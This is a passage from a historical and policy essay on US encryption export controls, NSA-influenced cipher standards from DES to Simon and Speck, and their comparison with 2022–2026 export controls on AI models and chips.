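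Without foreign messages to read, the NSA would have had little reason to want export controls, but the FBI would still have wanted to read the messages of American criminals. The controls therefore seem better described as the product of mixed motives than as a pretext, though the motives differed by agency. Human rights were a further motive for the State Department, which once delayed an American bank's export of encryption to its own branch in China because of that country's human rights record. A Swiss firm got the contract. In cases like this, the NSA took the blame for a decision it had not made.

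Many outsiders argued that the NSA would license only encryption it could break, so any licensed product must be weak. This suspicion was very hard to answer. As the committee pointed out, it rules out any agreement on an acceptable strength, because people would take the government's approval of any strength as a sign that it was weak. A regulator in that position can't restore trust by relaxing the rule. Still, the outsiders were right that 40-bit products were weak, as an undergraduate had demonstrated.

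### "If you knew what we knew"

Officials routinely told critics that anyone who knew what the government knew would agree with it. Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, gave a fuller version of this argument in 1982, writing that demands for the government's evidence were circular because they came from a basic distrust of public servants, and that the reasons for secrecy were often more sensitive than the technology itself. The National Research Council committee answered that such a claim "is essentially a plea for trust". People who fear that secrecy hides a bad policy are the least likely to give that trust.

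The committee was unusually well placed to test the claim. Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired it, and its 16 members included Ann Caracristi, who had retired from the NSA, and Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. Thirteen members obtained full security clearances and heard classified briefings, where they tried to ask the questions a suspicious but well-meaning outsider would have asked. They concluded that the classified details mattered for decisions about particular countries and cases but were not needed to debate the policy as a whole, and they published no classified annex.

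The committee admitted that it could not be sure the agencies had withheld nothing. It believed they had not, because several members knew the agencies' secret work from earlier jobs and heard nothing inconsistent with it, and because the agencies had every incentive to present their best evidence. The Defense and Commerce departments paid for the study, but that is less reason for doubt than usual because the committee disagreed with both.

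The committee, which had seen the evidence, accepted the stated rationale. It agreed that intelligence agencies benefited from the controls and that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. It still recommended relaxing them, starting with free export of 56-bit DES, because the harm to the security and competitiveness of American business was growing and the benefit was likely to shrink. It wanted to keep some controls to give the agencies more time. It also proposed that vendors give the government their technical specifications, including source code if necessary, in confidence.

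The National Research Council also recommended that Congress debate encryption policy in the open, since official secrecy on matters that affect many people "often leads to public distrust and resistance". In November 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department. The new rules let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, another system for giving officials access to keys.

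### Obedient vendors

Large companies almost always obeyed the controls, but many detested the policy. Some firms insisted on confidentiality when they testified to the National Research Council. Some of these firms feared that criticizing the policy would hurt their next licence application, and others feared losing Defense Department contracts. NSA officials described their relations with vendors as fairly harmonious, but the council's committee warned that a lack of complaints did not mean that companies supported the policy.

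Official statistics were misleading for a similar reason. Officials said that they approved nearly all applications, and within weeks. Vendors replied that they didn't file applications the NSA had informally told them it would refuse, and that officials started counting the time only after long negotiations over changes to the product. Government contacts told one company that approval to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices would be a formality. More than a year later, the company was still waiting.

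The committee observed that case-by-case licensing depends heavily on trust, because applicants who distrust the regulator see its judgments as arbitrary. Some vendors responded by over-complying, which left customers with weaker security. One removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including the authentication features that the rules would have allowed. Small firms without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

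Other firms found lawful ways around the rules. An American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add encryption and resell the program. RSA Data Security announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to write new encryption software, which might be stronger than anything the company could freely export. Individuals could get around the rules more easily with Fortify, a free program from Australia that restored 128-bit encryption to the export version of Netscape's browser.

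### PGP, on the network and on paper

The best-known evasion began with Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who feared domestic surveillance and wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He later said that the 1991 Senate bill had led him to release it that year, before the government could make such software illegal. Somebody else posted it to an internet discussion group, and copies were soon abroad, although Zimmermann had stated that nobody should use or download it outside the United States. Federal prosecutors began a criminal investigation of him in 1993 and closed it without charges in January 1996.

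Many people saw this as harassment, but it had a rationale. The committee explained that two copies of a good encryption program abroad would not threaten national security, while 20 million might. Because the rules did not take the number of users into account, the government's only tool was the general ban on unlicensed exports.

The State Department treated printed code differently from code on disk. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* printed working source code and, in the United States, came with a disk holding the same code. When the engineer Philip Karn asked whether he could export them, the department allowed the book but not the disk. Critics asked whether officials thought terrorists couldn't type. Officials reasoned that typing takes effort and introduces mistakes, and that a policy of denial depends on many small obstacles. The committee saw some sense in this reasoning,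 but also wrote that the controls looked "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed to an extreme.

PGP's supporters then showed that the export controls were easy to get around legally. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code of a new version in volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned and corrected the pages and released an international edition.

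Under the inequality given earlier, belief in the rationale could hardly have mattered for a foreigner who downloaded PGP, because the chance of a penalty was almost zero. It mattered more for the few Americans who wrote, posted and printed the software at some risk to themselves. Some of them felt a duty to disobey (a negative duty in the inequality), as did the vandals who cut down Toronto's cameras. Activists printed a short encryption program on T-shirts and declared the shirts munitions. One upload was enough to supply everyone else, so even a handful of determined objectors could defeat the controls.

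### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he had written and a program that implemented it, and to discuss both at open meetings. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in February 1995, arguing that the rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. The government replied that it was regulating what the code could do, not the ideas it expressed.

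Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment, and she later struck down the licensing rules as applied to it. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed, two to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced neither a firm deadline nor prompt review by a court. The vendors complained about much the same features.

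The victory was incomplete. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, then sent the case back to Judge Patel after the government changed the rules in January 2000. Karn had lost a similar challenge in Washington in 1996. In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the controls were valid.

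Bernstein did not have to prove that the safety rationale was a pretext, because the judges could object to how the government issued licences while assuming that it sincerely feared foreign encryption. His case shows that a rule can fail in court even when nobody refutes the reason for it.

### Other countries

America's Cold War allies had coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, and a joint Commerce Department and NSA study in 1996 found that every country that was a major producer of commercial encryption controlled its export to some extent. American rules were usually the strictest, though. For example, it was harder to send encryption from the United States to Britain than the other way round.

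The US government wanted other countries to adopt key escrow too, since foreign products without it would undercut American products that had it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, declined to recommend it. Its 1997 guidelines allowed governments to seek lawful access to encrypted data, but put more weight on users' freedom to choose and on market-led development. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil-liberties groups, cited the guidelines in favour of liberalisation and reported that they were shaping policy in a growing number of countries. The coalition was campaigning for liberalisation, but governments did move in that direction.

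American diplomats did better with the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country successor to CoCom. In December 1998 its members lifted controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits, and on mass-market products of up to 64. They also agreed to control mass-market software above 64 bits, which many of them had not done before. GILC worried that this would reverse the trend. But Wassenaar leaves each member to apply the list through its own laws, and governments that had agreed to the controls went on promoting their own industries. In January 1999 France, which had long restricted encryption at home, announced that it would allow 128-bit keys, and in June Germany declared its support for strong encryption without restrictions.

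### What ended the controls

On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift most export controls on commercial encryption, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Programmers could post source code publicly if they notified the government. According to the Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still required a review before sale, reporting after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern.

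One explanation for the change is that public disbelief had made the policy untenable. A rival one is that industry lobbied it away once foreigners could buy the same encryption elsewhere. The argument that they could do so had been weak in the early 1990s. In March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had a list of 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but it had obtained fewer than a tenth of those for which it had brochures. In the brochures, the committee found a British product that accepted one-character passwords and an Israeli one whose vendor held a master password. The Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign-made general-purpose software with encryption. Committed foreign buyers could get strong encryption, but it was not built into the programs most people used.

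By the end of the decade the argument was stronger. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than DES. The team judged the foreign products comparable in quality, on average, to American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobbying coalition that opposed the controls, helped pay for the survey. A count of products is also weak evidence of how many people used them. The German company Brokat is a better example. It offered banks stronger encryption than American browsers could legally provide abroad, and within four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software, although encryption was a tenth or less of its revenue.

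CSPRI, the George Washington University institute that hosts the *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, describes the survey as "arguably leading to changes in" the export control regime. The dates fit, as Hoffman's findings went to Congress in June 1999 and the White House agreed to relax the controls in September. But the appeals court's ruling for Bernstein in May would explain the timing equally well. Congress was also pressing for change, and by September committees in both chambers had approved bills to loosen the rules, though neither bill went further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

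The terms of the change are more informative. Freeing retail products addressed the software industry's complaints, and freeing published source code addressed the Bernstein case. Keeping licences for foreign governments and armies protected much of the original intelligence purpose. None of the changes were meant to persuade sceptics that the old rationale had been honest. The 1996 committee also strongly supports the commercial explanation, because its members had accepted the rationale and still recommended relaxation. Even if every American had trusted the NSA, foreign vendors would have sold the products that American vendors could not export, and American vendors would have complained.

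(Their complaints deserved some scepticism too. Industry groups put the sales at risk in the tens of billions of dollars a year. The committee could not pin the affected market down to within a factor of 100, and would only vouch for a floor of a few hundred million.)

The commercial explanation and the distrust explanation overlap, because distrust caused some of the lost sales. Hoffman and colleagues quote a federal advisory panel, which reported in 1998 that foreign governments and local security firms often told customers that all American encryption contained a back door for the US government. The panel blamed Washington's emphasis on key recovery. Distrust also prevented a compromise. From 1995 the government offered looser export rules in return for access to keys. The controls might have survived in a milder form if customers had trusted this arrangement, but they did not want it,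 and by 1999 the government had dropped the condition for 56-bit products. Commerce and foreign competition probably ended the controls, while distrust made them end sooner and more completely.

### The bill in 2015

Browsers and websites begin a secure connection by agreeing on a type of encryption. In 2015, many servers still offered the export-grade options, fifteen years after the rules stopped requiring them.

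In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network could alter a connection's opening messages so that the server used a 512-bit public key, the limit set by the 1992 deal. A bug in several browsers made them accept this key, which by then anyone could crack in under eight hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with valid security certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's own.

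Logjam followed in May, attacking a different method of exchanging keys that also had a 512-bit export version. After a week of preparatory calculations for one set of numbers, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used that set, so the researchers could break connections to about 7 per cent of the million most popular secure websites.

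Software makers share the blame because they could have deleted the old code at any time. But skeptics were right that export rules would weaken Americans' security, and the damage lasted far longer than either side expected in the 1990s.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The United States now applies to AI the same Commerce Department export regulations that took over commercial encryption in 1996. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) traces their spread from advanced chips in October 2022, to the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed models in a January 2025 framework, and then to a June 2026 order that required a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models. The government later rescinded the January 2025 framework.

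How well the technical comparison works depends on which of these the government is trying to control. Open weights are files that anyone can download and copy, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that they are more like encryption than centrifuges. Once one copy is abroad, controls on distribution can do little, as with PGP. The paper concludes that governments should regulate hardware instead.

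The 1996 committee had also found that controls were reasonably effective for encryption hardware, which customs officers could treat much like ordinary munitions, and far less so for software. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) extends the argument to AI chips. It compares them with the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and credits export controls on those ingredients with helping to make catastrophes rare. Chips come from a few factories through a concentrated supply chain, and the paper reports a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Smugglers do move chips, but they have to carry each one across a border, whereas PGP could be copied abroad once a single copy had left the country.

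A 2026 article in Lawfare rejects the more optimistic view of chip controls, arguing that three years of restrictions failed to open a lasting gap and may have hastened China's progress. Part of its evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The share of its traffic going to Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. This is a new form of foreign availability, and the figure is better evidence than a list of brochures because it measures use. But OpenRouter's customers are a particular group who can switch models easily and may be choosing on price. The figure does not show that Chinese models equal the best American ones, or what China would have built with unlimited chips.

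Closed AI models are easier to control than encryption software was. The company keeps the weights and customers send requests to its computers, so it can cut off foreign users within hours, whereas Netscape could not disable a browser that someone had already downloaded. Closed models are also harder to copy, because a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing, while one programmer could write PGP. Access controls can therefore work until foreign developers catch up and offer an equivalent.

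The dangers also differ. Encryption mostly protects its user, and the government complained that it could no longer read the messages. A model that can find and exploit software weaknesses could let its user attack other people. The case for restricting such a model is stronger on its face, although defenders also lose a useful tool, as American companies did in the 1990s.

Secrecy may be the closest parallel between the old encryption rules and the 2026 order. In ISACA's *when intelligence becomes a controlled capability*, a security practitioner compares the two and remarks that outsiders could hardly tell whether the government or Anthropic was right, because the order was unpublished and some of the facts were in dispute. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column by a veteran trade analyst, concludes that controlling models either too tightly or too loosely fails, and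 that it is better to innovate faster. In the 1990s Congress partly remedied the secrecy by having a committee of people with clearances, including known sceptics, examine the evidence and report in public. The committee took 18 months from its first meeting, and a frontier model would be several generations old by then.

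## Government-designed encryption, from DES to the ISO votes on Simon and Speck

Besides restricting encryption exports, the NSA helped design encryption for other people to use. Its staff both protected American secrets and read foreign ones, and a cipher (a method of scrambling data) with a hidden weakness would have made the reading much easier. So whenever the agency worked on a public cipher, outsiders had to decide whether to trust it, usually without knowing how the NSA had arrived at the design. In several cases the facts came out later, so we can check how accurate the suspicions were.

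### DES: strong tables and a short key

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. According to *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022), the bureau had no cryptographer on staff, so the NSA evaluated the entries. The NSA did not submit a design. "We felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust," Dickie George, an NSA official who had worked on the evaluation, recalled in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). The bureau chose an IBM design and adopted a modified version as DES in 1977.

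DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds, under a 56-bit key. In each round, bits of the message combine with bits of the key and pass through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes. Everything else in DES is simple enough to undo with algebra, so the tables are the obvious place to hide a trapdoor. IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them. It explained at a government workshop in September 1977 that the NSA had asked it to keep some of its test findings secret. Critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the tables and had made IBM shorten the key so that the agency could find any key by trying them all.

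Senate investigators looked into both charges, interviewing people at the NSA, IBM and elsewhere. Their study was classified, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published a four-page *Unclassified Summary* (1978). The committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, had "indirectly assisted" with the tables, and had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. Anyone who distrusted the NSA had little reason to be reassured, since the evidence stayed secret.

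Better evidence about the tables arrived around 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher mixes the same key bits into both messages, and these bits cancel out when the attacker compares the two. The attacker can therefore follow the difference through the cipher without knowing the key, and only the tables disturb it. DES resisted this attack far better than it would have with tables picked at random.

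*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explained shortly afterwards that IBM's designers had known about the attack in 1974 and had chosen the tables to defeat it. One of their rules ensures that an attacker who knows the difference between two inputs to a table can predict the difference between the outputs at most a quarter of the time. Other rules force the difference through at least 1.6 tables per round on average. An attacker has to predict it correctly for about 12 rounds, or some 19 tables, so the chance of success is at most one in 4¹⁹, roughly 275 billion. Biham and Shamir's best attack needed the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

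IBM kept its reasons secret because, after talks with the NSA, it accepted that publishing them would give away an attack that worked on many other ciphers. Critics had taken the secrecy as a sign of hidden weakness when it was protecting a hidden strength. Coppersmith helped design the tables and admits to strong opinions about them, but here nobody has to take an insider's word, because Biham and Shamir were outsiders trying to break the cipher. (The insiders disagree about who deserves the credit. George said the NSA changed the tables to strengthen them, while Coppersmith credits the IBM team.)

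The critics were right about the key length. Kostyuk and Landau cite an internal NSA history confirming that pressure from the agency forced IBM to accept a 56-bit key instead of the 64 bits it wanted. Removing those eight bits made the search for a key 256 times shorter. The machine that broke DES in 56 hours in 1998 would have needed about 20 months to find a 64-bit key after searching the same share of possible keys. But most scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years, and nobody openly broke a key for twenty, though the NSA may have been able to do it much sooner.

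Suspicion did not stop people using DES. Federal agencies had to have it, so manufacturers built it into their equipment, and banks, industry and some foreign governments used it too. Someone who rejected DES because of the tables could easily have chosen a weaker cipher, such as FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT, which was broken by an attack that DES had been designed to resist.

### The Clipper chip and key escrow

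In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. The stated rationale was that Americans would get strong encryption while the police could still listen to criminals. The chip used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, and so had about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. What made it controversial was key escrow, which was meant to work like this:

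1. The factory gives each chip a serial number and a permanent key. The government splits the key in two and stores the halves with different agencies.
2. When two people start a secure call, their phones agree on a new key for that call, and the chips scramble the speech with it.
3. Each chip also transmits a 128-bit tag. The tag holds the call's key (itself scrambled with the chip's permanent key), the serial number and a 16-bit checksum. A chip that receives a tag with the wrong checksum refuses to unscramble the call.
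4. Police with legal authority record the call, read the serial number from the tag and ask the two agencies for their halves of the permanent key.
5. They join the halves, recover the call's key and listen.

Because the key was split between two agencies, a corrupt official at one could not eavesdrop alone. But both agencies were part of the federal government, so the scheme offered little to people worried about the government itself.

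The administration tried to answer doubts about Skipjack by letting five outside experts examine it, including Walter Tuchman, who had worked on DES at IBM. They found no problems. When the NSA declassified the cipher in June 1998, researchers including Biham and Shamir attacked 16 of its 32 rounds within a day and 31 of them within months, but nobody has published a working attack on all 32. People who feared a secret flaw in Skipjack were therefore probably wrong, as they had been about the DES tables. This hardly mattered, because the government had publicly announced that the escrow system would give it access to encrypted communications.

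Officials repeatedly promised that using Clipper would be voluntary. Critics doubted this, because criminals would simply buy other encryption. They thought the scheme made sense only if the government meant to ban the alternatives later. In August 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, published FBI files obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, including a briefing document the FBI had sent to the National Security Council in February 1993, two months before Clipper was announced. The FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department had concluded that technical solutions "will only work if they are incorporated into *all* encryption products", and that this required legislation. A 1995 post on the Cypherpunks mailing list pointed out that an assistant attorney general had nevertheless assured senators in May 1994 that key escrow was voluntary.

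The files don't prove that the promise was a lie, since they record what three agencies wanted and the White House never proposed a ban. EPIC, which opposed Clipper, also saw only part of the record, because the FBI had withheld many documents and censored others. But critics had noticed that the rule fell short of its purpose, and from that they had worked out what officials were writing in private. The FBI really did fear losing its wiretaps, so the danger was not a pretext. If the government was dishonest, it was about how far it meant to go.

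NIST received 320 comments on its plan to make Clipper a federal standard, and only two were in favour. In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in early 1994, 80 per cent opposed the chip after hearing about it, and two-thirds thought the privacy of phone calls mattered more than police wiretaps. Many of them were probably hearing of the chip for the first time, so their answers depended heavily on the pollsters' description. NIST approved the standard in February 1994 anyway.

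Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while evading the escrow. Because a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, a computer could generate random tags until the receiving chip accepted one, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average, and send that tag in place of the real one. The police would then find a meaningless serial number and key. The people most determined to avoid the government could therefore have used an excellent NSA cipher without giving it access to their messages.

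Few people had a Clipper phone. The Justice Department was the only significant buyer, and the scheme had ended by 1996. Nobody faced a penalty for refusing, so the decision to buy depended entirely on whether the phone was worth having. Distrust made it less attractive but doesn't fully explain the low sales, because most people in the 1990s did not buy an encrypted phone of any kind.

### AES: a contest in public

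In 1997 NIST began looking to replace DES, and cryptographers had little reason to trust it. It had approved Clipper even though nearly every comment it received opposed the plan. In the year it approved Clipper, it had also preferred an NSA-backed method for digital signatures to the one industry already used. Kostyuk and Landau report that NIST's staff had objected to both inside a joint working group, but the NSA prevailed. Few outsiders knew this, so NIST was blamed for decisions its staff had opposed.

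This time NIST held an open competition. It asked for comments on the criteria, then invited ciphers with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Few academics came to the first workshop, so it scheduled later meetings to coincide with academic conferences and held one in Rome. Fifteen teams sent complete entries, only one of them wholly American. Researchers from around the world published attacks on the entries, and NIST reported on each stage. Officials worried about what would happen if the NSA submitted a cipher, or warned them of a flaw in another entry that the agency could not explain in public, but the NSA did neither. In 2001 NIST adopted Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

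People could use AES without having to trust NIST or the NSA, because they could read the design, the designers' reasons for it and other people's failed attempts to break it. Some years later the NSA gave them another reason to trust AES by approving it for classified American data, in equipment that the agency had certified. This would have been risky if the NSA had known a secret way to break AES, because a foreign agency might have found the same one.

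AES now protects web browsing and email across the world. The best published attack on the 128-bit version gets through 7 of its 10 rounds and would take about 2⁹⁹ steps, according to *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models can break ciphers. Openness was one reason AES succeeded. AES was also free, and everyone needed a replacement for DES, which was visibly failing.

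### Dual_EC and the Snowden documents

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, so software needs a source of random numbers to make them. The NSA designed one called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual_EC, which calculates its output from two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Finding the relation between two such points is practically impossible for an outsider, but whoever chooses them can start from a relation and keep it secret. That person could then use a little of the output to predict what would come next, including other people's keys.

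The NSA avoided the kind of scrutiny that AES had received by taking Dual_EC first to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), whose fees keep most universities out, and to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. ISO approved it in November 2005, according to *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, a set of slides by the Belgian researchers Ashur and Luykx. The slides quote the NSA's description of the effort as "a challenge in finesse". NIST approved Dual_EC in 2006.

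Dual_EC was far slower than its rivals, and in 2006 researchers showed that its output was not quite random. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson demonstrated that it could contain a back door. Kostyuk and Landau explain that NIST had asked whether anyone had corrupted the generator, and found no evidence of that, but should have asked whether anyone could have. According to the researchers' website Project Bullrun, ANSI, ISO and NIST all kept the standard despite the objections. Few programmers would have chosen such a slow generator themselves, but Menn (2017) reports in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* that the US government had paid the security company RSA $10 million to include it in a widely used toolkit.

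In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed the agency had tried to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Suspicion fell on Dual_EC, and within five days NIST reopened the standard for comment. The same month NIST strongly advised against using Dual_EC, and in April 2014 it removed it from its recommendations. Critics had suspected the standard since at least 2007, and they were right. The episode also gave foreign governments a precedent to cite, and Chinese officials have since alleged that American AI chips contain back doors.

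The damage to NIST was surprisingly limited. Some governments and companies wanted to develop their own standards, but Kostyuk and Landau found that no credible alternative had emerged almost a decade later. They partly credit the fifteen years of cooperation that had begun with AES. Landau had served on an advisory board that called for more money for NIST's computer security division. Cryptographers also kept sending NIST their work. Fluri and colleagues list 50 losing entries from its competition for hash functions, which ended in 2012, 63 from the one for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which began in 2016, and 55 from the one for small devices, which ran from 2019 to 2023.

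That is better evidence than an opinion poll, but people may keep using a standards body because they have no alternative. They could also do so fairly safely, since an open competition lets them check the result whatever they think of the host.

### Simon and Speck at ISO

The NSA had no open competitions to rely on. In June 2013, three months before newspapers exposed Dual_EC, it published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small, cheap devices. Simon works best in hardware and Speck in software. In autumn 2014 the American delegation proposed both as an ISO standard.

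Delegates from several allied countries objected. "I don't trust the designers," the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Menn, who reported that more than a dozen of the experts involved feared a back door. A German delegate asked how companies could rely on algorithms from a source that had compromised an ISO standard only a few years earlier. The British delegate Chris Mitchell supported the ciphers because "no one has succeeded in breaking the algorithms", but he agreed that trust in American government participants was "now non-existent". In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018), the security writer Bruce Schneier doubted that there was a back door.

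The technical evidence against Simon and Speck was thin. Cryptographers test a cipher by attacking versions with fewer rounds, and the proportion of rounds that they can't reach is its security margin. Fluri and colleagues, who include Dunkelman, list the best published attacks as of 2026:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Total rounds | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, smallest version | 23 | 32 | 28% |
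| Speck, smallest version | 14 | 22 | 36% |
| AES, 128-bit key | 7 | 10 | 30% |

By this measure, the smallest versions are about as far from being broken as AES is. Even the attack on 23 rounds of Simon is only about four and a half times faster than trying every key.

The delegates lacked an explanation of the design. Designers normally publish the attacks they tried and their reasons for choosing the number of rounds. The NSA published neither for four years, and its 2017 paper mostly cited other people's work. The paper put the security margins at around 30 per cent on average and never below 25. ISO experts added together the paper's estimates of how far various attacks might reach, and got margins between 12.5 and 27.8 per cent for every version of Simon but the smallest, and no more than 18.2 per cent for Speck. The NSA then halved one of its estimates, calling the original a very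 conservative upper bound. The NSA based its margins on attacks that researchers had published, while the experts based theirs on attacks that the NSA's paper implied might exist.

A thin security margin matters if someone has better attacks than the published ones, though it is not evidence of a back door. DES had shown that the NSA could know of an attack some fifteen years before the public did. At a meeting in Berlin in October 2017, delegates asked the NSA's representatives whether they had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later found, and whether they knew of any others. The representatives refused to answer. After the ciphers had failed at ISO, the NSA attested in its *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* that it knew of no technique that would let anyone exploit them. An earlier statement might have helped, but probably not much, since an agency with a secret attack would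 also deny having one.

The NSA made concessions instead, dropping every version except those that encrypt 128 bits at a time. That removed much of the point, since small devices were the reason for the ciphers. Countries voted three times:

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Many other countries abstained. ISO works by consensus, but a two-thirds majority may be enough when consensus is in doubt. The NSA later described the threshold as effectively 75 per cent. In April 2018, at a meeting in Wuhan, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group declared that this was "not a statement about the security or the quality of the algorithms". In the earlier votes, most of the countries that took a side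 had been willing to accept the NSA's ciphers, but a suspicious minority stopped them. The same amount of distrust would not have stopped them under a simple majority rule.

Dual_EC explains only part of the opposition. Opponents told Menn that there was no clear need for the ciphers, and the former head of the NSA's defensive division agreed that this was a legitimate question. Tomer Ashur, a Belgian delegate, blamed the agency's conduct. Computer Business Review quotes him as saying that its representatives would not justify their choices and attacked their critics as incompetent, whereas the Russians and Chinese, whose ciphers met less resistance, were much more cooperative. Ashur was one of the critics under attack, so his account of the representatives' behavior is partisan, but the contrast with AES supports his main complaint. Daemen and Rijmen had explained their design and left the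 judging to others, while the NSA withheld its reasoning and its employees edited the ISO draft.

ISO did, however, publish separate standards in late 2018 for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency tags, the small chips that identify goods in a supply chain (NSA, *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*). ISO/IEC (2026) reissued the Simon standard in March 2026. The ciphers' origin proved less of an obstacle for tags, perhaps because tag makers had a use for a very small cipher.

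## US chip export controls on China, 2022–2026

The chips that train AI models are easier to control than the encryption software of the 1990s, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced ones out of China. Officials cited military danger. Many people in Beijing, in allied capitals and in the chip industry thought Washington mainly wanted to hold back an economic rival. From 2025 they could also point out that the US government was taking a share of the revenue from the sales it allowed.

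### What the rules restrict

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They require a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, or equipment for making advanced chips. Americans also need a licence to help certain Chinese chip factories. *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022), a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, also lists new "foreign direct product" rules. These extend American controls to chips that foreign factories, such as those in Taiwan, make with American technology.

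The stated rationale was military. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS wanted to make it harder for China to buy or produce "certain high-end chips used in military applications". Another law firm's summary, ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), was blunter, predicting damage to China's chip and supercomputer industries and adding that this "was clearly the point". The two descriptions are compatible, since damaging China's chip industry would also make it harder for its military to get advanced chips.

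BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of calculations a chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the main limit of 4,800.

The 2022 version of the rule restricted a chip only if it also exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version of the H100 with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap, again citing China's military modernisation, and Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. Nvidia disliked the rule but complied with it to the letter, building products just inside the limit.

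### A lead, or a military danger?

Three weeks before the first rules came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave the speech that critics quote most often. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was no longer enough and that in advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, a summary for researchers at the government laboratory, also lent support to a commercial reading of the controls. It connected the rules with the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.

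Sullivan's speech is weaker evidence of an economic motive than it seems. He also said that advances in computing were driving military modernisation, and a government that believed this would want a large lead for security reasons alone. Officials also can't easily block only the military's chips, because civilian data centres can run military software. The breadth of the rule therefore fits a military motive and an economic one about equally well.

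The cost of the early controls is better evidence that the security concern was real. The controls stopped Nvidia, Intel and American makers of chip equipment from selling to one of their largest markets. A government that cared only about commerce probably would not have started by giving up those sales, although it might have done so to protect American AI developers from Chinese competitors.

### The H20 and the government's share

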